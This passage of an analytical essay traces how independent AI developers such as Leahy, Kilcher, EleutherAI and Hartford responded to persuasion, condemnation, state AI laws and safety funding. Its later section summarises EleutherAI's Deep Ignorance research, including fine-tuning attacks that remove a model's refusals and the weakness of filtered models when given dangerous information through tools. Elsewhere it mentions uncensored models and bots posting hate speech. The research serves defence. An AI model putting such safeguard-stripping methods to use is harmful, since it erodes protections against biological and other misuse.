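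Shevlane calls staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. When OpenAI published that largest version in November, its researchers reported that the machine-written disinformation they feared had not yet appeared on public platforms.

### Respect or argument

Soon after Leahy's announcement, commenters on a forum popular with the safety community disagreed about what had changed his mind. One thought he gave way because important people had made him feel valued. The commenter pointed out that, in his essay on why he would not release the model, Leahy dwelt on his personality, including his tendency to assume the worst, and wrote that he had thought OpenAI might ignore or antagonise him. The commenter also thought that Leahy saved some dignity after an embarrassing failure by making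 an elaborate public decision not to release the model. The commenter guessed that Leahy would have released it out of spite if anonymous strangers had made the same arguments abusively.

The main reply was that Leahy still planned to release after an hour-long call with friendly people from a prestigious company. If he had only wanted attention from important people, that call should have been enough. He also promised to read every message, not just those from famous researchers, and gave serious answers to critics who were plainly sneering at him. His reasons for changing his mind seemed clear and well thought out.

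The first commenter then explained that respect was a precondition for Leahy's change of mind, not the whole cause. The other accepted this but thought respect mattered less than the argument itself.

The order of the calls partly supports the second commenter. Both callers were respectful, but only Shlegeris argued that the norm mattered more than the model, and only his call changed the decision, so friendliness alone was not enough. It is unclear whether friendliness was necessary, because nobody made Shlegeris's argument to Leahy rudely. Leahy's polite answers to rude critics count against the guess about spite, though answering an insult politely is easier than abandoning 200 hours of work in response to one.

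The two calls differed in more than their arguments. Leahy already admired Shlegeris's institute but had come to distrust OpenAI, and by the second call he had had time to think about the first. Kristina Murphy and her colleagues found that tax offenders' sense of social identity helped explain why fair treatment was associated with compliance, and something similar may have happened here. Shlegeris was asking Leahy to act like a member of a group he already wanted to belong to. The Brown students might have found the same argument less moving.

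Leahy held the model back because he had come to share the aim, which Valerie Braithwaite calls commitment. The first commenter wrote that he "capitulated", but capitulation in Braithwaite's sense is a way to avoid trouble, and Leahy would have faced little trouble for releasing a weak model that most of his correspondents wanted released.

Another participant thought that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. The reply was that a private message might not have worked, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy if Leahy hadn't gone public. The Brown students' private emails went unanswered, although they had asked for technical help, not a debate about release. A developer who compared the two cases might conclude that threatening to publish is the way to get a hearing. Gatekeepers could avoid creating that impression by giving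 developers a contact address and answering their messages.

### How much four cases can prove

Only Leahy heard directly from people trying to change his mind, and only he never released his full-size model. This is consistent with respectful persuasion working, but it could easily be a coincidence. If exactly one of the four groups was going to withhold its model for its own reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the group safety researchers had talked to. Leahy had also publicly asked for counterarguments, which probably means he was easier to persuade than someone who hadn't, so his case is weak evidence of how often a similar call would succeed.

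Two of the groups also fit poorly into a study of independent developers. Salesforce is a big company, and Zellers worked with an established research institute. Leahy and the Brown students are the closest matches, but they differed in their motives, the quality of their models, what they asked OpenAI for and how OpenAI treated them.

The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. Leahy's case shows that a developer who is at first distrustful and drawn to what is forbidden can still change course within a week. Zellers's case shows that people will sometimes follow a norm they think is mistaken, at least for a few months. Neither the Brown students nor Salesforce seems to have acted out of anger, so a more polite approach would not necessarily have stopped them.

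Persuading Leahy also gained very little time. Even if his copy had been as good as OpenAI's, releasing it on 1 July would have put such a model online only 52 days before the Brown students did. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one developer's restraint lasts only until another publishes. A 52-day delay would still have been worth a couple of conversations, but Shlegeris wanted to encourage a lasting habit of caution, which is harder to measure. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared the decision to withhold GPT-2 to investing, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

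### What Leahy did next

A year after promising to support caution, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI to make a public copy of GPT-3. Some people in the safety community saw this as a relapse, but Leahy denied that the group favoured releasing everything. In a 2022 interview he said its policy had always been to argue for openness model by model. He also said its members had kept secret at least two discoveries that would make models more capable. The group later published one of them, that a model solves problems better when a user gets it to reason step by step. Leahy conceded that releasing GPT-J, the group's 6-billion-parameter model, might have been a mistake, although he didn't think it was.

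Shlegeris had changed Leahy's mind about a norm, but the safety community had no veto over Leahy's later work. Leahy still made his own judgements, which often favoured release. He talked to alignment researchers as he made them, and he thought the influence went both ways. By his count, five of EleutherAI's core members changed jobs because of the group, and four of them went to work on alignment.

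Leahy himself later became more cautious. In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment and kept its research private unless there was a reason to publish it. He wanted staff to be able to say, without harming their careers, that a result was too risky to share, which is close to what Shlegeris had asked of researchers in 2019. The next year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a campaign group. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US executive director and names the governments he has briefed on the risk of extinction, including those of the United States, Britain and Canada. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* proposes prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI.

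Leahy was a student when he set out to defy a request for caution, and seven years later he was campaigning for laws far stricter than that request. The taxpayers Braithwaite studied changed their postures much less, but most of them seldom dealt with the tax office, whereas Leahy spent the years after 2019 building large models and arguing about their dangers with the people he had once distrusted.

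The friendly reception Leahy received may have started this change. He wrote that he had expected hostility and found people open and helpful. But he was reading the safety community's work and admired one of its institutes before he trained his copy of GPT-2, so he might have changed anyway. The rapid progress of AI after 2019 also alarmed many people who had received no such welcome. And Leahy is well known partly because he changed so much, while developers who went on releasing models as before after a safety researcher called them have left much less of a record.

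## What followed public condemnation and proposed laws

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a developer with a doctorate in AI who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a model that imitated one of the most hateful forums on the internet. He expected other researchers to hate the release but went ahead with it anyway, and he left a full record of it. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done.

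### GPT-4chan

Kilcher started from GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had published a year earlier. He fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where users often post racist and antisemitic abuse. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reported that the training data contained 134.5 million posts from a period of three and a half years. Other researchers had already published this dataset, so anyone with some computing power and a few months could have built the same model.

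Kilcher then let bots post the model's output on /pol/ as if they were people. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, which Kilcher said was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. They wrote over 30,000 in all. On 3 June he explained the project in a video, called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet", and put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

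Hugging Face could have asked Kilcher to delay the release, though he might have refused. Andrey Kurenkov notes in the online magazine The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher contacted the company before he uploaded the model. Its staff were working on a way to restrict who could download a model but had not finished it, and nobody asked him to wait. Lewis Tunstall, a member of the staff, wrote afterwards that they probably should have.

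The first critics were fairly measured. In *Decision to Post*, on the model's page, KCramer accepted that somebody might train a model on 4chan posts and test it, but asked why Kilcher had let it post so much unfiltered abuse. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical-imaging researcher, suggested that people should have to register and describe their research before downloading such a model, as they do for some medical data. Kilcher asked her for an "actual, concrete instance of harm" that people couldn't cause with models already available. He was right that GPT-J was also public, but GPT-4chan saved a would-be troll the work of training it on 4chan posts, and three days after the release was too early to expect documented victims.

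Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first kept the model online because he thought researchers could learn from it. Within days his staff hurriedly added the download restriction, and then they blocked the model altogether. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the staff could find no licence or screening method that would limit it to research. By the time they blocked it, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. One user, whom nobody had criticised, had defiantly put a copy on the Internet Archive, explaining that he thought the model should be allowed.

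Kilcher told Vice that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling", and that he had limited the number of posts and withheld the code for the bots. On 7 June he tweeted that AI ethics people were just angry that he had "Rick rolled" them, meaning fooled them as a joke. Kilcher condemned the transphobic abuse that strangers sent Oakden-Rayner.

Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published their letter on 21 June, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and members of OpenAI's policy staff. They weren't all from the safety community: Arvind Narayanan also signed, and a year later he joined Jeremy Howard in arguing against making extinction the priority. The signers accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but wrote that Kilcher deserved censure for deploying his. They condemned the deployment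 while admitting that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing models.

Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, asks whether a single "AI community" exists. She describes the letter as coming from a couple of hundred credentialed researchers and addressing thousands, perhaps millions, of enthusiasts who use free tools. Google Brain researcher Dustin Tran opposed the unrestricted release but also disliked the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes him saying that condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

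Lawrence Sherman's theory would predict that Kilcher would respond to the letter with defiance, because he had reason to think it unfair, worked outside the universities that most of the signers came from, and showed no sign of shame. But within a year of flooding a forum with automated abuse, he was helping to run a project that policed trolls. This was Open Assistant, a volunteer chatbot whose members argued about whether it should have any limits. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers wrote and rated 161,443 messages in 35 languages to teach a model to be helpful. The guidelines told contributors to keep the assistant's replies polite and safety-aware. Moderators reviewed reports of hate speech and used a "Trollboard" that ranked users by how many complaints and negative ratings they had collected.

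The letter probably didn't prompt Open Assistant or its use of moderators. Kilcher said on a podcast, Super Data Science's *OpenAssistant* (2023), that the project grew out of a wish to copy ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Any project that collects text from thousands of strangers also needs moderators. Hugging Face sponsored Open Assistant and Tunstall contributed to it, so blocking GPT-4chan had not ended the company's relationship with Kilcher. Willison (2023) records in *4th November 2023* that the project closed in October 2023, after other teams had used its data.

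Kilcher's opinion of his critics had not softened. On the podcast that November, he said "doomers" get attention and money for predicting disaster, and large companies draft regulations to stop anyone from catching up. He liked alignment when it meant making an assistant do what its user wants, but didn't know how to engage with talk of AI destroying humanity. Kurenkov had predicted that Kilcher would feel "canceled" and ignore the criticism. But Kilcher had been attacking AI ethics researchers before GPT-4chan, so the letter can't have created this attitude, though it may have confirmed it.

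The condemnation also came too late to cause the release, but Kilcher's expectation of it may have contributed. Messages on his Discord server show that he had foreseen some of the outrage, and the video quickly became his fifth most watched, with 143,000 views. He didn't run advertisements on it, and Kurenkov thinks that curiosity and an abandoned plan for a research paper were also motives. Still, for someone who enjoys a scandal, having people who will reliably be outraged is part of the attraction. A private request to delay would have given him less to enjoy than the open letter did.

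### Effective accelerationism

A month before Kilcher's video, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a movement that made fun of the safety community. Its name, effective accelerationism or e/acc, parodied effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had worked in physics and quantum computing.

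Verdon and another founder, who goes by bayeslord, described its origins in a 2023 conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen. In the transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon says that a few people met in late-night audio chats on Twitter and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". They decided to troll effective altruists, and Verdon thought a user called Zesty came up with the name. Bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government to contain dangerous technology, though Bostrom had discussed both as possible remedies with grave dangers of their own. Bayeslord feared that people sympathetic to such ideas were gaining money and political influence.

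No funder had turned these men down, and nobody had condemned a model of theirs. They were reacting to power they thought others were accumulating, which is consistent with Richard Ngo's argument. But bayeslord also said the label spread because many people already held the beliefs, and Verdon traced his own to frustration with how little physics had progressed since the 1970s. On this account, the movement's beliefs did not come from the safety community, which gave it only an opponent and a joke name.

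The founders set out those convictions in July 2022, in Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a theory in physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and want to speed it up until intelligence spreads beyond the solar system. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the intelligence does not have to be human.

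Their case against regulation rests on a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, if *w* is the fitness of each member of a population, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies:

rate of change of average *w* ∝ variance of *w*.

They conclude that society should let many developers try many things, because regulators reduce the variety that adaptation depends on. The theorem describes natural selection, which raises the average partly by eliminating the losers. That offers little reassurance if one developer's failure could hurt everybody, as the safety community fears. People also can't derive what they should want from a tendency in physics. One reader illustrated this by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

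When they were more serious, the founders sounded less hostile to safety work. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes bayeslord calling the engineering of reliable AI "valuable work", while adding that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". He accepted part of the safety community's aim but rejected its right to lead. Valerie Braithwaite's scales could measure this mixture of resistance and dismissiveness, which a single label would not capture.

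The best-known supporters of e/acc were investors and company founders. The New Atlantis names Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and says that many supporters did not work on AI. Another investor, Lonsdale, presented e/acc on his podcast page as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". A campaigner for higher birth rates looking for allies told The Independent that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations. The newspaper describes e/acc as a loose network of people sharing memes and blog posts.

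In the conversation with Andreessen, one speaker applauded a recent leak of model weights and wanted more like it. Some small developers surely agreed. But they had reasons to publish models before e/acc existed, as EleutherAI's history shows, and there is no good evidence that the movement changed what they released. Investors in AI companies would have a financial reason to oppose restrictions regardless of how safety researchers behaved.

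The hostility was mutual. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes accelerationism as an ideology that "could pose a unique threat" because its followers might deliberately set powerful AI loose. In March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that they were frightening people at non-profits into demanding the kind of regulation that accelerationists opposed.

### California's SB 1047

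In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing disasters. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group central to the safety community. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action. Many developers thought the bill was aimed at them, although this time nobody was condemning a particular developer.

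Legislators amended the bill heavily before passing it at the end of August. The final text covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The developer had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on these duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with modified copies.

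Critics made several claims about how the bill would affect small developers. Some of these claims were more accurate for the first version than for the final one.

| Claim | February 2024 text | August 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| It covers models that small groups train | Not at first, but possibly within years | No, because of the $100 million minimum |
| It makes people who fine-tune models responsible | No, the duties stay with the original developer | Only above $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
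| Developers must be able to switch off every downloaded copy | The wording was unclear | No, only copies they control |
| Developers could go to prison | Only for lying in a sworn certificate | No, legislators removed the perjury clause |
| Companies might stop publishing weights | Plausible | Less likely, but still possible |

The first claim had some basis because the original text also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Training gets cheaper every year, and if the cost of matching a $100 million model fell 2.5-fold annually, as Andrej Karpathy estimated for GPT-2, a small company could match it for about $1 million after five years. The company might have claimed an exemption if its model was no more capable than others already judged safe, but it would still have had to do the paperwork. The $100 million minimum removed this problem.

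The final limit on fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, was far beyond any hobbyist's reach. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). To reach the limit with a 70-billion-parameter model, a developer would need about 71 trillion tokens, nearly five times what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models from scratch. People who fine-tune models at home typically use a tiny fraction of that.

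The critics' best argument was that companies would stop publishing weights. Independent developers depend on those weights, and a company that might be held responsible for a stranger's modifications has a reason not to release its models. Jeremy Howard, who by then ran a small laboratory called Answer.AI, repeated his 2023 point that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model's safety. This was a strong objection to the bill's first version, under which developers had to rule out hazardous capabilities to get an exemption, but a weaker one to the later duty of reasonable care. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the threshold, so the danger was to future releases.

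EleutherAI joined Mozilla and Hugging Face that August in a letter warning legislators about the bill's effect on open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had just founded a start-up, wrote in Fortune that the bill would harm academics and small companies. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it too. After winning some amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

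Some opponents also accused the bill's backers of self-interest. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had helped found a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained from the bill. He gave up his stake that July and challenged the investors on the other side to do the same. The opposition continued, which suggests that suspicion of the backers' motives was not the main obstacle.

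Legislators had added the $100 million minimum by early summer, but Li and EleutherAI raised their objections in August. This timing suggests that they either feared the indirect effects more than the direct ones or did not trust the thresholds to hold. Their objections were resistance in Braithwaite's sense, since they tried to change the law through letters and articles, and none of these critics published a dangerous model in protest.

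Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. One reason he gave was that its focus on the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. This was nearly the reverse of the small developers' complaint, and developers who celebrated the veto had little reason to welcome it.

### Laws for large companies only

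After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a group advising on rules for advanced AI. The group's report helped shape SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audits, reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
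| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (in force from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

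SB 53 dropped the requirements that had most worried people who publish or use open weights. It has no shutdown rule, and it doesn't hold a company responsible for what others do with modified copies of its models.

Opposition in the name of small developers seems to have faded. SB 53 did not attract letters and petitions on the scale of those in 2024. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, praised the drafters of the new bill for their restraint and their respect for technical reality. This fits the idea that developers opposed SB 1047 because of how it would affect them, and stopped when that threat went away.

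But so much changed between the two bills that it is hard to say which change mattered. The new one covered fewer people, imposed lighter duties and carried less liability. Newsom had also given Li, a leading critic, a part in designing the policy, the kind of hearing Braithwaite's resistant nursing-home directors felt they had been denied. Her role could have made the law seem fairer, or the report could have produced a law with less to object to. Nobody surveyed independent developers before and after, and some of those who stopped writing letters may just have lost interest.

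Wealthier opponents remained active. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the launch in August 2025 of Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees that supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes those who don't. It started with more than $100 million, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the search company Perplexity and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that by spring 2026 the network claimed to have raised $140 million, and Andreessen was dismissing warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

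In 2024 investors often presented themselves as defenders of start-ups and open source. When the new laws spared both, the investors complained instead that fifty states would each write different rules. Different state rules can be a burden, especially for a company that operates in every state. But because the investors found a new argument when the old one no longer applied, their opposition probably didn't depend on the old one. Legislators who want to win over independent developers should not take the investors' continued anger as a sign that they have failed.

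### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November Amodei proposed a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

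Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Kilcher and members of r/LocalLLaMA had been making the same accusation for years, so the 2026 calls for a slowdown can't have created this suspicion. But when the leaders of four rival companies made those calls, it must have looked to many developers like confirmation.

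The charge of regulatory capture is only partly convincing. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a delay that lets competitors catch up. The leading companies were only about three months ahead of the best open-weight model, so a wait of up to 90 days could use up most of that lead if competitors did not have to wait too. But the largest companies can most easily afford outside testing and resident evaluators, and a government that can block risky training could later extend that power to smaller developers. Whether the plan is capture depends on where its threshold is set and who is allowed to lower it.

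The most prominent objections came from people other than hobbyists. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company in September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it was racing to build the self-improving AI that it warned about. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. Four years earlier, e/acc's founders had bonded over mocking AI safety.

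Independent developers had less at stake in this dispute than the companies did. Amodei's plan covered frontier laboratories, and he opposed a general pause. The plan would affect people who fine-tune models mainly by delaying the American weights they build on, and they could still download Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers who object anyway may be worried about a later law with a lower threshold, or may simply dislike Anthropic helping to write it.

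## Who pays independent developers, and what follows

The new laws don't restrict most independent developers, but these developers still need someone to pay for their chips and time. A safety funder can therefore affect a developer's plans more directly than a legislator can. It is harder to find out whether a funder's decisions also change the developer's attitude, partly because funders keep most refusals private.

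### What safety funders will pay for

Safety funders have far more money than they did a few years ago. The estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, add up to about $1.8 billion for the year, though some of the money is counted twice. The table shows some of the funders that a developer might approach or hear about.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
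|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly its own research, with some calls for applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Rounds of applications |
| Lightcone Commons | Not yet active | $20 million | Rounds about every three months |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Public proposals, with individual grant-makers deciding |
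| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | Closing | Applications at any time |

The figure for Coefficient Giving includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general, so it is higher than some counts of its AI grants.

Coefficient Giving steers applicants by topic. In 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it offered roughly $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which described 21 research topics. One of its favourites was finding new ways to make models misbehave despite their developers' efforts, so somebody skilled at breaking safeguards could have applied. It set a high bar for proposals to build new kinds of model that would be easier to understand, and it wanted any such model to be at least as good as Pythia, a set of research models from EleutherAI. The funder was evidently willing to pay people to build models if the purpose was safety, but a developer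 who just wanted to publish a better chatbot had no obvious topic to apply under.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, judged each case separately. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by one of its managers, describes an unsuccessful application full of buzzwords and backed by several people in the community. After reading it carefully, the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research into making models more capable. Most often, though, the managers refused a project because they thought it would achieve too little for the money.

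Some donors wanted the fund to be stricter. One said they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 immediately if they had not suspected that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. A fund that relaxed its standards to please developers might therefore lose donors. One manager admitted that nobody could be sure the grants did more good than harm. Another manager thought the side effects of safety research were fairly small, and guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident.

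In August 2026 the fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back. They moved most pending applications to Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and donors choose which evaluators to follow. Independent developers can still apply for funding from EA Funds, which had housed the old fund and has started a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund takes applications at any time and usually gives less than $150,000.

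The old fund's lead also said that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had created legal risks for the charity behind the fund, and that over time the lead had begun to avoid them. A developer could therefore have been refused a grant for reasons unrelated to safety, and might well have taken the refusal as disapproval.

### Refusals without reasons

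In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the fund's departing chair, says the managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs. Half of applicants heard back within 29 days, but some waited far longer. The chair had stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because the managers were overwhelmed.

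The fund did not publish its reasons for refusing people. *Select examples of adverse selection* explains that some reasons rest on private information, that writing them up takes time, and that publishing them could look like "punching down" and cause more anger. Other funders might also copy a judgement that was partly subjective. These are mostly arguments against telling the public, so a funder could still tell the applicant, but fund managers said they lacked the time to do much of that too. One wrote fairly detailed feedback for an applicant but was advised not to send it, and didn't.

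In *Hamp's Shortform*, Hamp describes asking EA Funds for a small grant after volunteering for almost a year to build a local community. EA Funds sent a generic rejection and asked for feedback on its application process. Hamp called this "extremely demotivating" and wished the funder had spent a minute on feedback in return. This is close to what Valerie Braithwaite calls resistance, because Hamp still wanted to hear from the funder. But Hamp was not an AI developer and had no model to release.

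EA Funds now plans quarterly reports with examples of what the new fund paid for and why. It has made no similar promise about refusals, where an explanation would most affect a developer's attitude. A developer whose project fell just short may get the same email as one whose work the managers consider dangerous, and either could reasonably assume their work was rejected as dangerous.

### EleutherAI's backers

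EleutherAI got its early hardware on terms that few safety funders would have offered. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that CoreWeave, then a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing, had offered its chips in exchange for an open-source model like GPT-3 that its customers could use. The volunteers had calculated that training such a model on Google's free chips would take more than two years. They had already chosen to release a model before CoreWeave approached them, but the deal made a release easier and also required one.

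Connor Leahy also asked the Long-Term Future Fund to support EleutherAI. One of the fund's managers later recalled telling him that the group seemed to be doing mostly capabilities research, but that the fund would be interested in paying for alignment research. Leahy, however, has said that EleutherAI never released anything that would advance the most capable models.

This is the clearest public case of a safety funder refusing an independent developer, but the manager gave no date for the refusal, so nobody can use the public record to compare EleutherAI's releases before and after it. Leahy later founded an alignment company and now campaigns for strict laws. The refusal probably didn't cause that, but his case doesn't fit the expectation that a refusal makes a developer defiant. The fund had told him what it would pay for, which may have made the refusal easier to accept.

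After EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023, foundations kept asking Stella Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). They had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had raised about $137 million in donations in its first four years and then created a company that could take investors' money.

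Biderman had already turned down a chance to do the same. A prominent venture capitalist had promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget of under $3 million, if it gave up its charitable status. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled the pay of staff they hired away from it. The story of the offer presumably comes from Biderman, who had an interest in reassuring donors, but it supports the view that developers act on their own principles, since a group that cared mainly about money or size would probably have accepted.

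The Chronicle lists Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI among EleutherAI's backers. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability, or how a model produces its answers, and to hire other researchers to help. That averages about $660,000 a year, more than a fifth of the budget the Chronicle reported. Like the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy was willing to support safety research by people at EleutherAI, and it tied this grant to one researcher's work.

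This grant can't explain EleutherAI's caution, because the group was already weighing what to release and withholding some discoveries in its early years. The grant may have helped the group do more safety research, but EleutherAI was moving away from large models anyway and might have done so with other donors' money.

### Open-weight models that lack dangerous knowledge

EleutherAI's best-known recent safety work is a good test of whether safety grants deserve the credit. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, wanted to make an open-weight model that stays safe even when somebody tries to undo its safeguards. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its dangerous knowledge intact, so they tried to stop the model from learning that knowledge at all.

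The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched for terms common in research relevant to biological weapons and passed documents with fewer than two such terms, which were over 91 per cent of the total. A small language model then identified which of the rest were actually about the dangerous topics. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them with biology questions that were harmless in themselves but indicated dangerous knowledge.

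The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of question, and their general abilities did not measurably suffer. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The two-stage filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

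The method has some large gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool, and no defence the researchers tested withstood that combined with fine-tuning. Their attack ran for only about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined person could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be collecting good text to train on, since the harmless version of that text made for research, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000. The models were small, and filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

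If the method works on much larger models, it would reduce the need to persuade some developers. Eric Hartford could remove such a model's refusals, but he couldn't easily teach it the biology it had never learned. Those who train models from scratch would still have to cooperate, and most of the strong open-weight models come from companies.

The acknowledgements thank CoreWeave for chips used to develop the filters, a fellowship in Cambridge for part of O'Brien's support, and the operators of Isambard, a British computing cluster, for the attack experiments. They also thank Belrose, among others, for helpful discussions. The British government's institute contributed staff. The acknowledgements do not name Open Philanthropy, though its support for EleutherAI might have covered some shared costs. But the original idea was Biderman's, and one of the main backers was the company that had wanted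 a public copy of GPT-3. The project is therefore better evidence that EleutherAI's staff cared about safety and worked well with a government institute than that a safety funder bought their cooperation.

The researchers released the code and, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered*, 18 models, including one trained on unfiltered text. They withheld the dangerous documents they had filtered out, which would have been useful to an attacker. EleutherAI was still deciding case by case what to release, as Leahy said it always had.

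### Andreessen Horowitz's grants

A developer who dislikes the safety funders' terms can seek funding elsewhere. In August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz began giving grants to open-source developers. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, praised projects that were "removing censorship from LLM outputs", and others that ran models on weak computers or studied security flaws. The firm described the funding as grants rather than investments, so that recipients would not be under pressure to make money.

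Hartford, one of the first recipients, told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project it paid for. Its only condition was that it could decide whether he should thank it when he released the model. It also planned a dinner for recipients, hoping some would come up with ideas for companies. Hartford had released his first uncensored models and published his reasons by May, about three months before the announcement, so the grant can't have given him his views, but it made acting on them easier.

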